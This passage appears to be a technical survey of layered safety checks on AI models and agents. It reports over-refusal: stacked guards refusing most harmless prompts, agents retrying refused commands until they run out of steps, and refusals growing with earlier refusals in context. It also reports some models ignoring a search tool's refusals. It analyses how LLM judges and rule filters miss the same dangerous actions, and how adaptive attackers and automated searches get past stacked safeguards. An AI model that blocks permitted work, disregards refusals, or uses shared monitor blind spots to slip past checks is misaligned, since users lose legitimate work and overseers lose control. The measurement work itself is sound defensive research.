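With *m* at 10% and β at 10%, two layers jointly miss 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%. Three layers jointly miss about 1.07%. The rate never falls below 1%, however many layers the operator adds, because the common cause makes them all fail together.

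The choice of model matters most when deciding whether to add another layer. In the table, every layer misses 10%. The middle column uses the hard and easy requests from the earlier example. The last column uses a β of 46%, which gives two layers the same joint miss rate as in the middle column.

| Layers | Joint misses if independent | If a tenth of requests are hard for all | If 46% of misses have a common cause |
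|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

An operator who had measured only the first two layers could not tell which of the last two columns described their system. In one, a third layer would stop one in three of the remaining harmful requests, and in the other almost none. Engineers therefore also use models with more parameters, which describe separately how often two, three or more components fail together. The handbook of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists two such models alongside the beta factor.

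### A measurement on agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often real safety layers miss the same dangers. The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as commands to delete files or change access rights. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions to block, 379 as harmless and 180 as deserving a warning. Yang counted misses among the actions to block and false alarms among the harmless ones.

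Five layers judged every action. One was a set of 174 rules, each looking for a fixed pattern in the action's text. The other four were language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every layer could answer allow, warn, block or review, where review means passing the decision to a human. In the results that follow, a review counts as a catch unless otherwise noted.

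Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. Both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses (φ) was 0.43. The rule layer alone missed more, 75 actions or 13.4%, but it and Opus both missed only 7, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Haiku works the same way as Opus, and it helped Opus far less than the rule layer did, even though it is more accurate.

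A third judge added little. Haiku and Opus both missed 29 actions, and Sonnet caught only three of those. If the models' misses had been independent, all three would have missed only about one action in common. Using a judge from a different company didn't help much either. Yang later ran a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections of test actions, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other.

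Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of this overlap came from cases that are hard for every judge, depending on which layers were used to measure difficulty and how reviews were scored. The rest may come from something else the judges share or from difficulty the method missed. Contrary to one suspicion, disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were not more likely to defeat two judges at once.

### Overlap in false alarms

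Overlap is harmful when layers miss the same dangers but useful when they raise the same false alarms, because two layers that flag the same harmless action block it only once. Of the 379 harmless actions, Opus flagged 16, Sonnet flagged 4, and Haiku flagged 18. Under a veto rule, the three judges together would block between 18 (4.7%) and 38 (10%) of these actions, depending on how much their flags overlap.

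The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions. Six of these were the same, whereas about one would be expected if the two layers' false alarms were independent. All six were ordinary commands that resembled data theft or network probing. Because of this overlap, the pair would block 28 harmless actions instead of about 33. The other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so the total for each of those pairs is nearly the sum of the two layers' false alarms. A layer that misses different dangers may also flag different harmless actions.

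A judge's error rates can also depend heavily on how someone runs it. In an earlier set of results, a judge recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 dangerous actions and flagged 6 harmless ones. When Yang reran that version under different conditions, it missed 21 and flagged 76. The newer Sonnet 5, used in the main comparison, missed 95 and flagged 4. Despite these changes, the judges still missed much the same actions as one another, while the rules missed different ones.

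### Counting equivalent layers

To compare stacks, Yang converts each stack's joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers, which is how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate if each had the stack's average miss rate. The average is the geometric mean *g*, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates.

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

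For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 10.5% and the joint miss rate is 5.2%, so the result is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or 1.32. Together, the two judges are about as effective as one and a third independent ones. For the rule layer and Opus, the result is 2.06, slightly above two because they missed the same actions a little less often than independence predicts.

The lowest possible value is often more than 1, which makes the measure easy to misread. Suppose one layer misses 1% of harmful requests and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The second layer adds nothing, and the joint miss rate is 1%. But *g* is 7.1%, so the formula gives 1.74 equivalent layers. Yang calls this lowest value the floor and reports it for every stack:

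floor = ln(lowest miss rate in the stack) / ln(*g*)

| Stack | Joint misses expected if independent, of 560 | Joint misses observed | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 6 | 29 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 10 | 49 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Haiku + Opus + Sonnet | 1 | 26 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Rules + Opus | 8 | 7 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 13 | 10 | 2.13 | 1.06 |

The number of equivalent layers measures how independently the layers fail, not how well they protect. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful requests score a perfect 2 but let 25% through, while two layers that miss exactly the same 1% score 1 and let only 1% through. An operator choosing between stacks should compare their joint miss rates first, then use the number of equivalent layers to see how much the layers' shared misses contribute to those rates.

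### Better rules, no better stack

Developers usually report how accurate a layer is by itself. Yang checked whether this predicts what the layer adds to others. For each of the four possible stacks of three judges from the set of four, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed and a new layer would catch, then added up the counts. A review counts as a miss in this comparison.

The rule layer added 86 catches, while a fourth judge added 22. Yang then gave the rule layer an extra pack of rules for cloud computing. Its own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, a clear improvement by the usual standard, but it still added the same 86 catches. Nearly all the actions the pack newly caught came from one of the three collections, where every judge had already caught them.

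The pack even made the rule layer's misses look more like the judges'. It removed misses that the judges did not share, so shared misses made up a larger part of the remainder. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in conventional software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

One pack of rules is a small sample, and other additions may well catch something new. A crude set of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions but still caught 9 that the judges missed. Extra caution can be wasted just as the extra rules were. If a team lowers its filter's threshold, the filter will miss fewer dangerous requests, but if the other layers already caught those requests, users get more false alarms and no more protection. The team can find this out only by counting the dangerous requests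 that got through the entire stack before the change and no longer do.

### When a layer asks for review

A verdict of review leaves the decision about an action to a person. This works if someone examines the action carefully, but the danger may get through if nobody does. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other layer, so its results depend heavily on whether review counts as a catch or a miss.

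Yang reports five conclusions that reversed with the scoring, though some of them are better described as changes of degree.

| Conclusion about | If review counts as a catch | If review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | φ of 0.15 to 0.25, the weakest | φ of at least 0.33, like the rest |
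| Rules plus a judge against two judges | Rules significantly better in 6 of 12 comparisons | Better in all 12 |
| What a fourth judge adds to the three Claude models | 21 catches | 13 catches |
| Equivalent layers when GPT-5.5 joins a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57, above pairs of Claude judges | 1.34 to 1.44, with about half the advantage |

In each case, counting reviews as catches made the judge that often deferred look better. Yang recommends reporting the results both ways, because the right count depends on who reviews the flagged cases. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers did no better with the 47 actions that GPT-5.5 sent to them, about 41 would get through. Adding the 8 that GPT-5.5 missed outright gives a miss rate of 8.7%, close to the pessimistic figure. Reviewers would probably do better than those testers,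 because they would see fewer prompts and know that a judge had found something suspicious.

### Whether different mechanisms are enough

Several of Yang's own findings suggest that an operator who pairs a language model with a set of fixed rules should still worry about shared misses.

The rule layer did well mainly on test actions its developers had already worked with. They had tuned the rules on one of the three collections and added more after seeing failures on another, and the rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each. The third collection covered cloud accounts, databases and similar systems that the standard rules were not written for, and there the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. These misses happened because the agent was working in a different environment, not because of an attacker.

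Independence helps little when a layer misses so much. A judge that misses 10% and an independent rule layer that misses 53% would jointly miss 5.3%, about the same as Haiku and Opus together, whose errors overlap heavily. With reviews counted as misses, stacks of rules plus one judge did significantly better than stacks of two judges in all twelve comparisons on the collection that had led to new rules. On the unfamiliar collection, the stacks with rules did better in only one of the twelve, even counting differences of any size.

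Even the independence of the layers' misses is uncertain. The rule layer and Opus missed seven actions together, a count small enough to be compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. The upper end is nearly twice the rate that independence predicts. Yang formally tested whether the rules and each judge were close enough to independent, and none of the four pairs passed, mostly because there was too little data. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges.

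Results were less favourable on another team's test material. Yang ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky command-line scripts from a public benchmark, and every layer missed most of them. When the rules were paired with a judge, the overlap in their misses was about halfway between complete overlap and what independence would produce. These pairs still overlapped less than pairs of judges did, but much of their advantage was gone. This fits the difficulty model, in which layers that otherwise have little in common fail together on material that is hard for all of them.

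The most serious limitation for security is that none of these tests included an adversary who adapted to the layers. Adaptive attackers can defeat layered pipelines, and a seven-layer study by Alotaibi and colleagues that did include one found positive correlations in all fifteen pairs of layers it measured. Yang warns operators not to treat a score of two equivalent layers as protection against an attacker seeking joint misses. A joint miss rate is an average that counts each action in a fixed set once, but an attacker who finds one action that every layer misses can repeat it until someone notices and changes a layer.

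## How false refusals accumulate across layers

Overlap between layers weakens protection but also reduces false refusals. An operator who adds a layer that works differently from the rest should therefore expect the system's false refusal rate to rise by nearly that layer's full false-alarm rate.

### The least and the most a stack can refuse

Under a veto rule, a stack refuses the fewest harmless requests when its layers are nested, so that the strictest layer flags everything the others flag. It refuses the most when no two layers ever flag the same request. Therefore

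largest single rate ≤ false-alarm rate of the stack ≤ sum of the rates

with a ceiling of 100% if the sum is larger than that. For the three layers in the earlier example, which each miss 10% and falsely flag 2%, independence gives almost the maximum of false alarms but is a long way from the worst case for misses:

| Overlap between the three layers | Joint misses | False alarms of the stack |
|---|---|---|
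| Complete | 10% | 2% |
| As much as chance produces | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| None | 0% | 6% |

Moving from completely overlapping layers to independent ones divides the misses by a hundred and roughly triples the false alarms. Because harm is rare, the additional false alarms far outnumber the additional harmful requests stopped. Among a million requests of which 100 are harmful, the change stops about 10 more harmful requests and flags about 38,800 more harmless ones.

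Two layers can overlap in their misses without overlapping in their false alarms, and vice versa. The correlation formula for misses also applies to false alarms, with a separate φ for harmless requests. The ideal stack would combine layers that miss different dangerous requests but flag the same harmless ones, and an operator can find such layers only by testing candidates on both dangerous and harmless requests.

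The bounds also assume that each layer handles a request the same way in the stack as it does alone. This holds for filters that all read the same text, but it can fail when one layer changes what another receives.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards separately and then assembled them around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. Five of the safeguards judge text or activations and can block:

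- a filter for passages that the model finds improbable
- a filter for unusual tokens
- a guard model, which is a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters that checks both the prompt and the answer
- a probe on one of the model's middle layers
- a probe on one of its early layers

The other two change how the model answers. A priming prompt adds an instruction that inclines the model to refuse. An aggregator makes four copies of the user's prompt, alters a tenth of the characters in each, and has the model respond to all four. It then returns an answer or a refusal, whichever is in the majority among the four responses.

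Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to flag 1% of a separate collection of 805 ordinary instructions. They tried 100 harmless prompts from a benchmark that pairs each one with a similar harmful prompt, and 400 from OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. They counted a false refusal whenever a filter blocked a prompt or the model declined to answer it.

| Safeguard | Refused, of the 100 matched prompts | Refused, of the 400 OR-Bench prompts |
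|---|---|---|
| None (the model alone) | 8% | 16% |
| Improbable-text filter | 8% | 16% |
| Unusual-token filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
| Aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Prompts refused by at least one member alone | 60% | 90% |
| Expected if the members refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| All seven assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

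At least one member refused 60% of the matched prompts. This is well below the 81% expected if the members refused independently, so many of their refusals fell on the same prompts. If the strictest member had refused every prompt that any other member refused, the figure would have been 39%, that member's own rate.

However, the comparison with 81% exaggerates this overlap. Every member's rate includes the 8% that the model refuses by itself, so the independence formula counts those refusals seven times. If every member shares those eight prompts and only its additional refusals are independent, the expected total is about 68%. Overlap between the safeguards themselves therefore lowered the total by about 8 points rather than 21. The assembled stack's 83% is far above this corrected figure. On OR-Bench, the stack answered only 2 of the 400 prompts.

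### Refusals that no single layer produced

The stack refused all 60 prompts that at least one layer had refused when run alone, plus 23 that every layer had let through. If each layer had behaved in the stack as it did alone, the stack would have refused only those 60.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the additional refusals to interactions, chiefly involving the priming prompt and the aggregator. An invented example shows how these two could produce a new refusal. A user asks an innocent question about poisonous plants. With the priming prompt alone, the model is more inclined to refuse, but it answers because the question is clear. With the aggregator alone, the model receives four misspelled copies of the question and refuses each with a probability of 20%. The aggregator refuses if the model refuses at least three copies, which happens only 3% of the time. With both layers, the priming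 prompt raises the probability for each copy to 60%, and the aggregator refuses 48% of the time.

They also suggest that the probes contribute by scoring activations that the other layers have already altered. But in the stack they describe, the probes score the original prompt before the priming prompt or the aggregator acts, so those two layers probably account for more of the 23. They don't report a false-refusal rate for that pair alone, which would help settle the question.

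If every layer is a filter that reads the same text, a team can therefore calculate the stack's refusals from separate tests, as long as it records which prompts each filter flags. If a layer rewrites the prompt, adds instructions or changes how the model generates its answer, the team has to run harmless requests through the whole stack. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a probe adds a warning to the agent's context when a file or web page looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, according to Anthropic. A mistaken warning could lead the agent to abandon legitimate work that the permission check would have allowed.

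### What the extra refusals bought

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured protection, using an automated search fitted to the safeguards it had to get past. Without safeguards, the search got a harmful answer on 74% of attempts. Five of the seven safeguards made no detectable difference, leaving the success rate between 72% and 75%. The aggregator reduced it to 65% and the guard model to 3%.

| Configuration | Harmless matched prompts refused | Success of the automated search |
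|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 8% | 74% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 3% |
| The six other safeguards | 82% | 57% |
| All seven | 83% | 2% |

Adding the six other safeguards to the guard model more than tripled false refusals and reduced the search's success by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. Without the guard model, the six safeguards refused most harmless prompts, and the search still succeeded more than half the time.

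Estimates from single layers also overstated the protection of the assembled stack in every case where the search succeeded often enough to compare. For the six safeguards without the guard model, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the search had beaten all six individually on the same 47% of harmful requests, but it beat the assembled six on 57%. Four pairs of safeguards showed similar gaps of 7 to 9 points, and none of the pairs did better than its stronger member alone. With all seven safeguards in place, the search succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison.

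The best argument for keeping some of the weaker layers is the result of a second automated search, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. The guard model had worked very well against the first search but did little against the second, which succeeded 22% of the time without safeguards and 19% with the guard. The priming prompt, which had no effect on the first search, reduced the second one's success rate to 7%. An operator who had kept only the guard model would therefore have had little protection from the second search. However, the priming prompt also made the system refuse 39% of the matched harmless prompts.

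The size of these effects probably doesn't apply to current products. Vicuna-7B is old and small, nobody tuned the seven safeguards to work together, and the test prompts were much harder than most of what users ask. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, also from 2023, but it refused half of the matched prompts with no safeguards added. With all seven, it refused every harmless prompt in both collections, which left no room to study how the refusals combined. The interaction itself doesn't depend on the model's age, but its size has to be measured in each stack.

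### Why test prompts give higher rates

XSTest and OR-Bench measure how often models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 such prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. It also contains 200 harmful prompts, so that a model can't score well by answering everything. For OR-Bench, Cui, Chiang, Stoica and Hsieh used language models to rewrite harmful prompts into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound dangerous.

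*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to test 19 guard models, rewriting safety policy violations into harmless items on the same topics. The guards tended to miss violations more often than they flagged harmless text, so a single guard is not necessarily overcautious.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, reports results for several guard models, including the group's own, also called PGuard. The paper compares the two benchmarks with Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The table shows how often some of the guards flagged prompts that the group treats as harmless.

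| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| GradSafe | 14.9% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| PGuard (one version) | 10.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 7.4% |

All five guards flag well under 1% of Alpaca, but GradSafe's rate on XSTest is about a hundred times its rate on Alpaca. Which guard performs best also depends on the benchmark. WildGuard flags the least of XSTest but the most of OR-Bench, and YuFeng-XGuard flags almost nothing in OR-Bench but a tenth of WildChat. The WildChat rates may overstate false alarms, because real users also write prompts that a guard should flag.

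These differences arise because a false-refusal rate is an average over a particular mix of prompts. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the middle probe flagged about 2% of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold, 15% of the OR-Bench prompts and 26% of the matched prompts. The rate on real traffic depends on how often users ask questions like these:

overall rate = share of hard prompts × rate on hard prompts + share of ordinary prompts × rate on ordinary prompts

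If 1% of harmless traffic resembled the matched prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary instructions, the probe would flag 0.01 × 26% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.2%. If that share were 10%, it would flag 4.4%. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals similarly depended on the task in language models asked to answer as various kinds of people. The models wrongly refused 14.7% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, but only 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

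These benchmarks are useful for comparing versions of the same stack because they produce enough refusals to measure. An operator who wants to know how many customers the stack will refuse has to test it on a sample of those customers' requests. People whose work resembles the hard prompts, such as the biologists who tried Fable 5 at its launch, will see a much higher refusal rate than average.

### Many steps in one task

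An agent's layers check each action separately, so a long task gives them many chances to stop harmless work. The formula for independent layers also applies to independent steps. If each step has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
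| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5.9% (three independent layers at 2%) | 45% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

To keep the probability of any false refusal below 5% over 50 harmless steps, the whole stack could flag only 0.1% of them. If three independent layers shared that limit equally, each could flag about 0.03%.

Real steps are seldom independent. A 2% rate still produces one false alarm per 50 steps on average, but dependence changes how the alarms are distributed across tasks. If they all occur in a few unusual tasks, those tasks stop repeatedly while most finish without interruption. As with layers, the share of 50-step tasks with at least one false alarm could range from 2%, if the alarms always occur in the same tasks, to 100%, if no task has more than one.

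One refusal can also make the next more likely. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that placed examples of earlier refusals in an agent's context and then gave it ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused 0% of the tasks with no such examples, 0.9% with one, 9.2% with five, and 14.8% with twenty. The effect varied between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B refused only 0.8% with twenty examples, while a small Gemma model started at 15.7% and rose to 20.8%. For models like Llama, applying the independence formula to a rate measured without earlier refusals in context would therefore underestimate the refusals in a session that already contains several.

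### Whether a false alarm ends the task

The formula gives the probability of a false alarm, but a false alarm matters much less if the agent can recover from it. Anthropic acknowledges that even auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem if each false alarm ended the session. After a denial, the agent can try another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to a single retry.

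A false alarm is more disruptive if the retries are also denied. Suppose each retry has a 30% chance of denial. Auto mode asks the user after three denials in a row, and such a run would begin at 0.4% × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.036%, of steps. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one such interruption is about 2%, compared with 18% for at least one false alarm. If there is no user to ask, auto mode ends the process instead.

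Retries help less when the agent cannot find an alternative that the layer accepts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes this failure in agents whose models were further trained to resist attacks. The software treats a mistaken refusal as an ordinary error and retries, the model refuses for the same reason, and this repeats until the agent uses up the steps allowed for the task.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses auto mode, include a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work. The figure alone can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't separate correct denials from false ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 tool calls would have a 10% chance of at least one false denial, even if the agent attempted nothing dangerous.

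Multi-agent tasks add more points at which a check can fail. When one Claude agent delegates work to another, a classifier reviews the assignment and can deny it. When the results come back, a classifier reviews the second agent's actions again but can only attach a warning. An operator who copies this design limits the added refusals to the start of each handoff, although a mistaken warning may still make the first agent distrust good results.

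### Measurements in agent systems

Many studies report false alarms per action, but users care more about whether their task gets finished. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted the harmless coding tasks in which an approver, a layer that allows or blocks an agent's commands, blocked the necessary command at least once. They built 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but in one the program that the command starts also destroys a protected file, while in the other the program is harmless.

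The existing approvers blocked between 0% and 15.7% of the harmless tasks, but they also gave little protection. Between 63% and 94% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 72% when nothing was checked. Wu and colleagues then tried a stricter approver of their own, a language model that read the whole conversation. It reduced harm to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks but blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones.

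The solution was to run each command in a sealed copy of the project first and show the approver what the command had changed. Harm fell further, to 7.8%, and false blocks fell to 1.0%. Using a model's prediction of the effects instead reduced harm to 3.9% but left false blocks at 61.8%. The tasks exaggerate the advantage of a trial run because the text of the command never reveals the danger, but they show that better information can reduce both errors, whereas extra strictness only trades one for the other.

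A layer may also block legitimate actions because it checks material it was not trained to judge. In *Parallax* (2026), an agent system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration and 18 (36%) in its maximum-security configuration. The stricter configuration ran every type of action through a classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions in text. This classifier produced 14 of the 18 false alarms. It flagged ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, with complete confidence, so a small change to the threshold would not have helped.

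*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested language models as gates that either let an agent's action proceed or hold it for review. Across 30 model configurations and 106 workplace scenarios, the models wrongly held 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones. They did especially badly when a safe action resembled a famous scandal. In one scenario, 24 of the 30 configurations held a debt notice to a single person, even though signed checks confirmed the debt and its legal basis. The notice resembled those in Australia's Robodebt affair, in which the government sent out unlawful debt notices.

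These scenarios are deliberately difficult, and the share of wrongful holds depends on who decides what counts as authorised. It rose to 41.1% when the majority view of three other raters replaced the original labels. A request for approval also counts as a hold, but it disrupts the user less than a refusal if someone can answer quickly.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports a different measure, the share of alarms that are false, which was between 39.4% and 57.9% for widely used agent monitors. This differs from the percentage of safe runs flagged because it also depends on how many unsafe runs the test contains. The share would be higher in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are rarer.

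### When one component refuses another

One component's refusal reaches the user only if the next component passes it on. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this with a search tool that refused to return results for questions its documents couldn't answer. Two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly accepted the refusal, and the share of these questions they declined to answer rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 nearly always answered anyway, declining only 3.2% of the time. The refusals in this experiment were correct, but an agent that ignores correct refusals may ignore false ones too. A system built on such an agent may therefore produce fewer false refusals than its components' rates predict, and also get less protection from those components.

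An early refusal can also prevent later layers from running. *RefusalBench* (2026) discusses automated biology, in which a language model designs a genetic sequence and a separate screening step checks it before a laboratory makes the molecule. If the model wrongly refuses, the process ends before the more specialised check can clear the design. Researchers have mostly studied model refusals and sequence screening separately. *RefusalBench* measures refusals of single prompts and leaves the completion rate of whole processes like this one to future work.

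## When safety constraints leave no permitted action

When a safety layer blocks an action, the agent can try another only if the stack permits one. Two layers may each allow many actions but have none in common, so one or the other blocks whatever the agent proposes. Control engineers have studied this problem closely because a moving machine has to do something at every moment. For simple systems, they can calculate exactly when it will occur.

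### One barrier

Suppose a robot is driving along a corridor towards a wall. An engineer describes safety with a function *h* of the robot's state *x*. States with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 are safe and form the safe set, while states with *h*(*x*) < 0 are unsafe. Here *h* can be the distance to the wall in metres.

Checking that *h* is still positive would be too late, because a robot one centimetre from the wall may be moving at full speed. The engineer therefore limits how fast *h* may fall:

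rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*(*x*)

The condition allows *h* to fall quickly far from the wall, where *h* is large, but not at all at the edge of the safe set, where *h* is zero. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function if every state has at least one action that satisfies this condition. A robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition stays there, provided the model of its motion is right.

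The number α sets how early the robot brakes, and a smaller α means more caution. In the corridor, the condition limits the robot's speed to α times its distance from the wall. With α at 1, the robot may travel at 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away. With α at 4, it may still travel at 2 metres per second when it is half a metre away.

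The robot's ordinary controller still chooses where to go, and the barrier only corrects it. At each moment a computer solves a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program:

choose the action *u* that minimises (*u* − intended action)², subject to the barrier condition

A chatbot's filter usually allows or blocks, whereas this safety filter returns the permitted action closest to the one the controller commands. If the limit is 2 metres per second, a command of 1 passes unchanged and a command of 3 is reduced to 2.

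### Two walls

Now put the robot between two walls, at positions 0 and *L*. It moves at a chosen speed *u*, with positive values meaning to the right, plus a disturbance of up to *D* in either direction, such as a gust of wind. Each wall has its own filter, which keeps the robot at least a margin δ away and allows for the worst gust:

left wall: *u* ≥ *D* − α(*x* − δ)

right wall: *u* ≤ α(*L* − δ − *x*) − *D*

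Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of the permitted range:

width = α(*L* − 2δ) − 2*D*

The position *x* cancels, so the width is the same everywhere in the corridor. The table shows the limits at the midpoint when α is 1, the corridor is 4 metres long and *D* is 1 metre per second.

| Margin at each wall | Left filter requires | Right filter requires | Width of the permitted range |
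|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | *u* ≥ −1 | *u* ≤ 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 m | *u* ≥ −0.5 | *u* ≤ 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 m | *u* ≥ 0 | *u* ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | *u* ≥ 0.5 | *u* ≤ −0.5 | −1 (no permitted speed) |

With margins of 1.5 metres, the robot would have to move right to satisfy one filter and left to satisfy the other. Testing either filter alone would not reveal this conflict, because each permits many speeds at every position.

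The corridor still has a metre of space outside both margins, and the robot could stay in it by pushing back harder against the wind near the edges. The filters conflict at α = 1 because they brake the robot early. Raising α to 3 allows the harder push and gives a permitted range of width 1.

Several small increases in caution can have the same effect as one large one. Suppose the margins start at 0.5 metres, and three teams each make one setting 20% more cautious.

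| Change | Width of the permitted range |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Margin from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Assumed disturbance from 1 to 1.2 | 0.6 |
| α from 1 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| All three | −0.16 |

Each change alone leaves the robot some freedom, but together they leave none. The two margins add because they take space from opposite ends, whereas only the strictest of several limits on the same purchase mattered. If the engineers chose the margin to allow for wind, they have also allowed for the same gust twice. They could reduce *D* by accepting a small probability of a stronger gust.

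### Blocked, stuck or slow

A robot that isn't getting anywhere may have no permitted action, but there are other explanations, and they call for different repairs.

If the constraints conflict, the quadratic program has no solution. This can happen even with one wall. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) warns that a limit on a machine's state and a limit on its controls can each be satisfiable alone but not together. In the corridor, a robot with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second can't hold its position against a gust of 1 metre per second, so near the edge of the safe set the filter requires a retreat that the motor can't deliver.

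In a deadlock, the program has a solution at every moment, and the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal. For example, a robot might drive east towards a goal behind two pillars that stand too close together to pass between, and enter the pocket between them. Backing out is permitted, but the filter chooses the permitted motion closest to "straight ahead", which is to stand still. The robot therefore stays in the pocket, although a route around the pillars exists.

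*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) shows where such deadlocks occur. They lie on the edge of the safe set, often where the boundaries of several barriers meet, at points where the barriers' corrections exactly cancel the intended motion. It also derives a condition for whether a deadlock is stable. After a small push, a robot escapes an unstable deadlock but settles back into a stable one.

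A robot may also be slow without being stuck. Suppose it is 2 metres from a single wall, there is no wind, and its goal is to get within 10 centimetres of the wall at a target speed of 1 metre per second. This takes 1.9 seconds without a filter, 3.3 seconds with α at 1, and 30 seconds with α at 0.1. The robot always has a permitted action and keeps approaching its goal, so raising α or allowing more time is enough.

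Software agents can fail in all of these ways. An agent that keeps retrying a command after the same refusal is in something like a deadlock. It may have other permitted actions, but it keeps proposing the action closest to its original plan. Loosening a filter would free it, but so would a better plan, unless the layers conflict and leave no permitted action.

### When several barriers are compatible

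Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call a set of constraints compatible in a given state if at least one action satisfies them all. They use an exact test for this. Write each constraint as

*c*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ · *u* ≥ 0

where *d*ᵢ is the direction in which an action helps to satisfy constraint *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the room to spare if the controller does nothing. Now multiply the constraints by weights of zero or more, chosen so that the directions cancel, and add them up. The action *u* disappears, which leaves a number that no action can change. If that number is negative for any such choice of weights, the constraints conflict. Otherwise they are compatible.

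In the corridor, the directions are +1 for the left wall and −1 for the right, so equal weights cancel them. The sum of the two *c* terms is α(*L* − 2δ) − 2*D*, which is the width formula again.

Suppose a machine must keep each of several quantities, such as a drone's height and horizontal position, between a lower and an upper limit. Cohen and colleagues used the test to prove that these constraints are always compatible if the controls can influence each quantity separately and every upper limit exceeds its lower limit. In the corridor without wind, this means the robot always has a permitted speed unless the two margins meet.

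But the result doesn't account for wind or limits on the controls, and either can cause a conflict in the corridor. The proof also uses the same braking parameters for the two barriers in each pair so that certain terms cancel. Two teams working separately would have no particular reason to choose matching parameters.

Reis and colleagues give other conditions under which the program has a solution. It has one if there is only a single barrier, or if the machine has no drift, meaning that it stays where it is when the controller does nothing. Without drift, doing nothing leaves *h* unchanged for every barrier, which satisfies them all, however many there are. For a machine that does drift, they give a condition on the barriers' combined directions that must hold in each state the machine might reach.

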